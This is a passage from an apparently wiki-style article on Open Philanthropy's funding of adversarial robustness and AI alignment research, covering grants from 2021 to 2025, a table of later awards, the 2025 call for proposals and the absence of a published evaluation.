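Open Philanthropy announced the results in April 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives the total as $16,604,737, which Open Philanthropy updated in May 2025. This is about three times the total of the twelve robustness grants. The record names 24 researchers. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks, and one was listed under "Other". If the list is complete, the average award was about $692,000, more than twice the median robustness grant. The awards usually covered a shorter period than the robustness grants.

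None of the twelve robustness recipients is on the list. The record uses the word "include," so the list may be incomplete. The record doesn't show who applied. The twelve may have chosen not to apply because they already had funding until 2024, or some may have applied and been rejected.

An existing grant did not disqualify applicants. David Krueger at Cambridge, who already had $250,000 from Open Philanthropy, was among the successful ones. Five of the 24 worked at Berkeley, MIT or Stanford, so the call funded different people at three of the same universities.

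### Later robustness grants

Open Philanthropy kept making robustness grants after 2021, including two to members of the original twelve. It recommended $343,235 over three years for Raghunathan's work on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon, about four times her postdoctoral grant. At roughly $114,000 a year, it was close to what most of the 2021 professors had received. Xie's second grant, listed in Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz*, was smaller and supported two graduate students.

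The others went to people outside the twelve. Open Philanthropy recommended $575,000 for Matthias Bethge's research at Tübingen, in the same words as the 2021 grants, "as a means to improve AI safety". Open Philanthropy also gave $170,000 to Purdue University for Xiangyu Zhang's work on protecting language models from adversarial attacks. Including Xiao's grant, the later awards were:

| Recipient | University | Amount | Date | Length | Subject |
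|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Probably 2022 | 3 years | Adversarial examples |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State, then Wisconsin–Madison | $200,000 | August 2022 | 3 years | Adversarial robustness |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | January 2023 | Not given | Adversarial robustness |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Probably 2023 | Not given | Adversarial robustness |
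| Xiangyu Zhang | Purdue | $170,000 | Not given | Not given | Robustness of language models |

The five grants total $1,402,235:

$343,235 + $200,000 + $114,000 + $575,000 + $170,000 = $1,402,235

That sum, two-thirds of which went to the three new recipients, is 26% of the 2021 total and about a twelfth of the money from the alignment call. So Open Philanthropy continued to support the subject, but on a smaller scale and mostly through new people. Of these grants and the original twelve, only Zhang's has a stated purpose that mentions language models, although several of the 2021 recipients had begun working on them without a new grant description.

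The descriptions of the grants to Raghunathan, Bethge and Zhang are undated, so the years for Raghunathan and Bethge are less certain than those for Xiao and Xie. Bethge's grant was also missing from Open Philanthropy's list of grants to the University of Tübingen, which showed only the 2021 awards to Hein and Brendel. The database may have filed Bethge's grant separately because its record spells the city "Tuebingen", or the list may predate the grant. The credit in Hein's 2025 paper could refer to Bethge's grant, though Hein's own is still more likely.

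One other award might belong in the table. Longterm Wiki's *University of Southern California*, which describes Robin Jia's 2021 grant, also lists $512,000 to the university in 2024, without naming a researcher or purpose. The award may have been a second grant to Jia, but Open Philanthropy funded many subjects besides AI, and the university is large. If it was for robustness, the later total would rise to about $1.9 million.

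### The 2025 call for proposals

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had again made attacks on models a named priority. Its call for work on technical AI safety invited proposals in 21 research areas, with expressions of interest due by 15 April. It grouped the areas into categories and listed adversarial machine learning first, though the order may mean little. The subject had not been on the list in 2021.

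The 2025 call was also much more flexible about funding. Open Philanthropy said it would consider anything from quick payments for access to commercial models to the first funding for a new research organisation. The call was open, and robustness researchers could apply under a named heading. Separate calls covered AI governance and tests of what AI systems can do.

### Open Philanthropy's evaluation of its grants

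Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an evaluation of the robustness grants. According to Karnofsky, the plan for 2020 was to develop an evaluation process sound enough that the organisation could start hiring more people for an Impact Evaluation team. Instead it "temporarily deprioritized" that work.

The pause cannot fully explain the missing evaluation. Most of the 2021 grants ran until 2024, so nobody could have assessed their full results in 2021. Karnofsky also wrote that Open Philanthropy planned to resume evaluation work, and by 2024 it had been three years. It could have compared the grant recipients with the 24 alignment researchers, whose regular reports should have made their progress easier to follow.

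Without a published evaluation, the best public evidence of the staff's opinion is the second grants to Raghunathan and Xie, which suggest that Open Philanthropy still thought well of both researchers. They are weaker evidence about the results of the first grants, because they came so soon. Raghunathan's second grant, if it dates from 2022, came at most 16 months after her first, and Xie's came when his first still had a year to run. The lack of a second grant for the other ten is even harder to interpret, since Open Philanthropy did not say which of them had asked for one.
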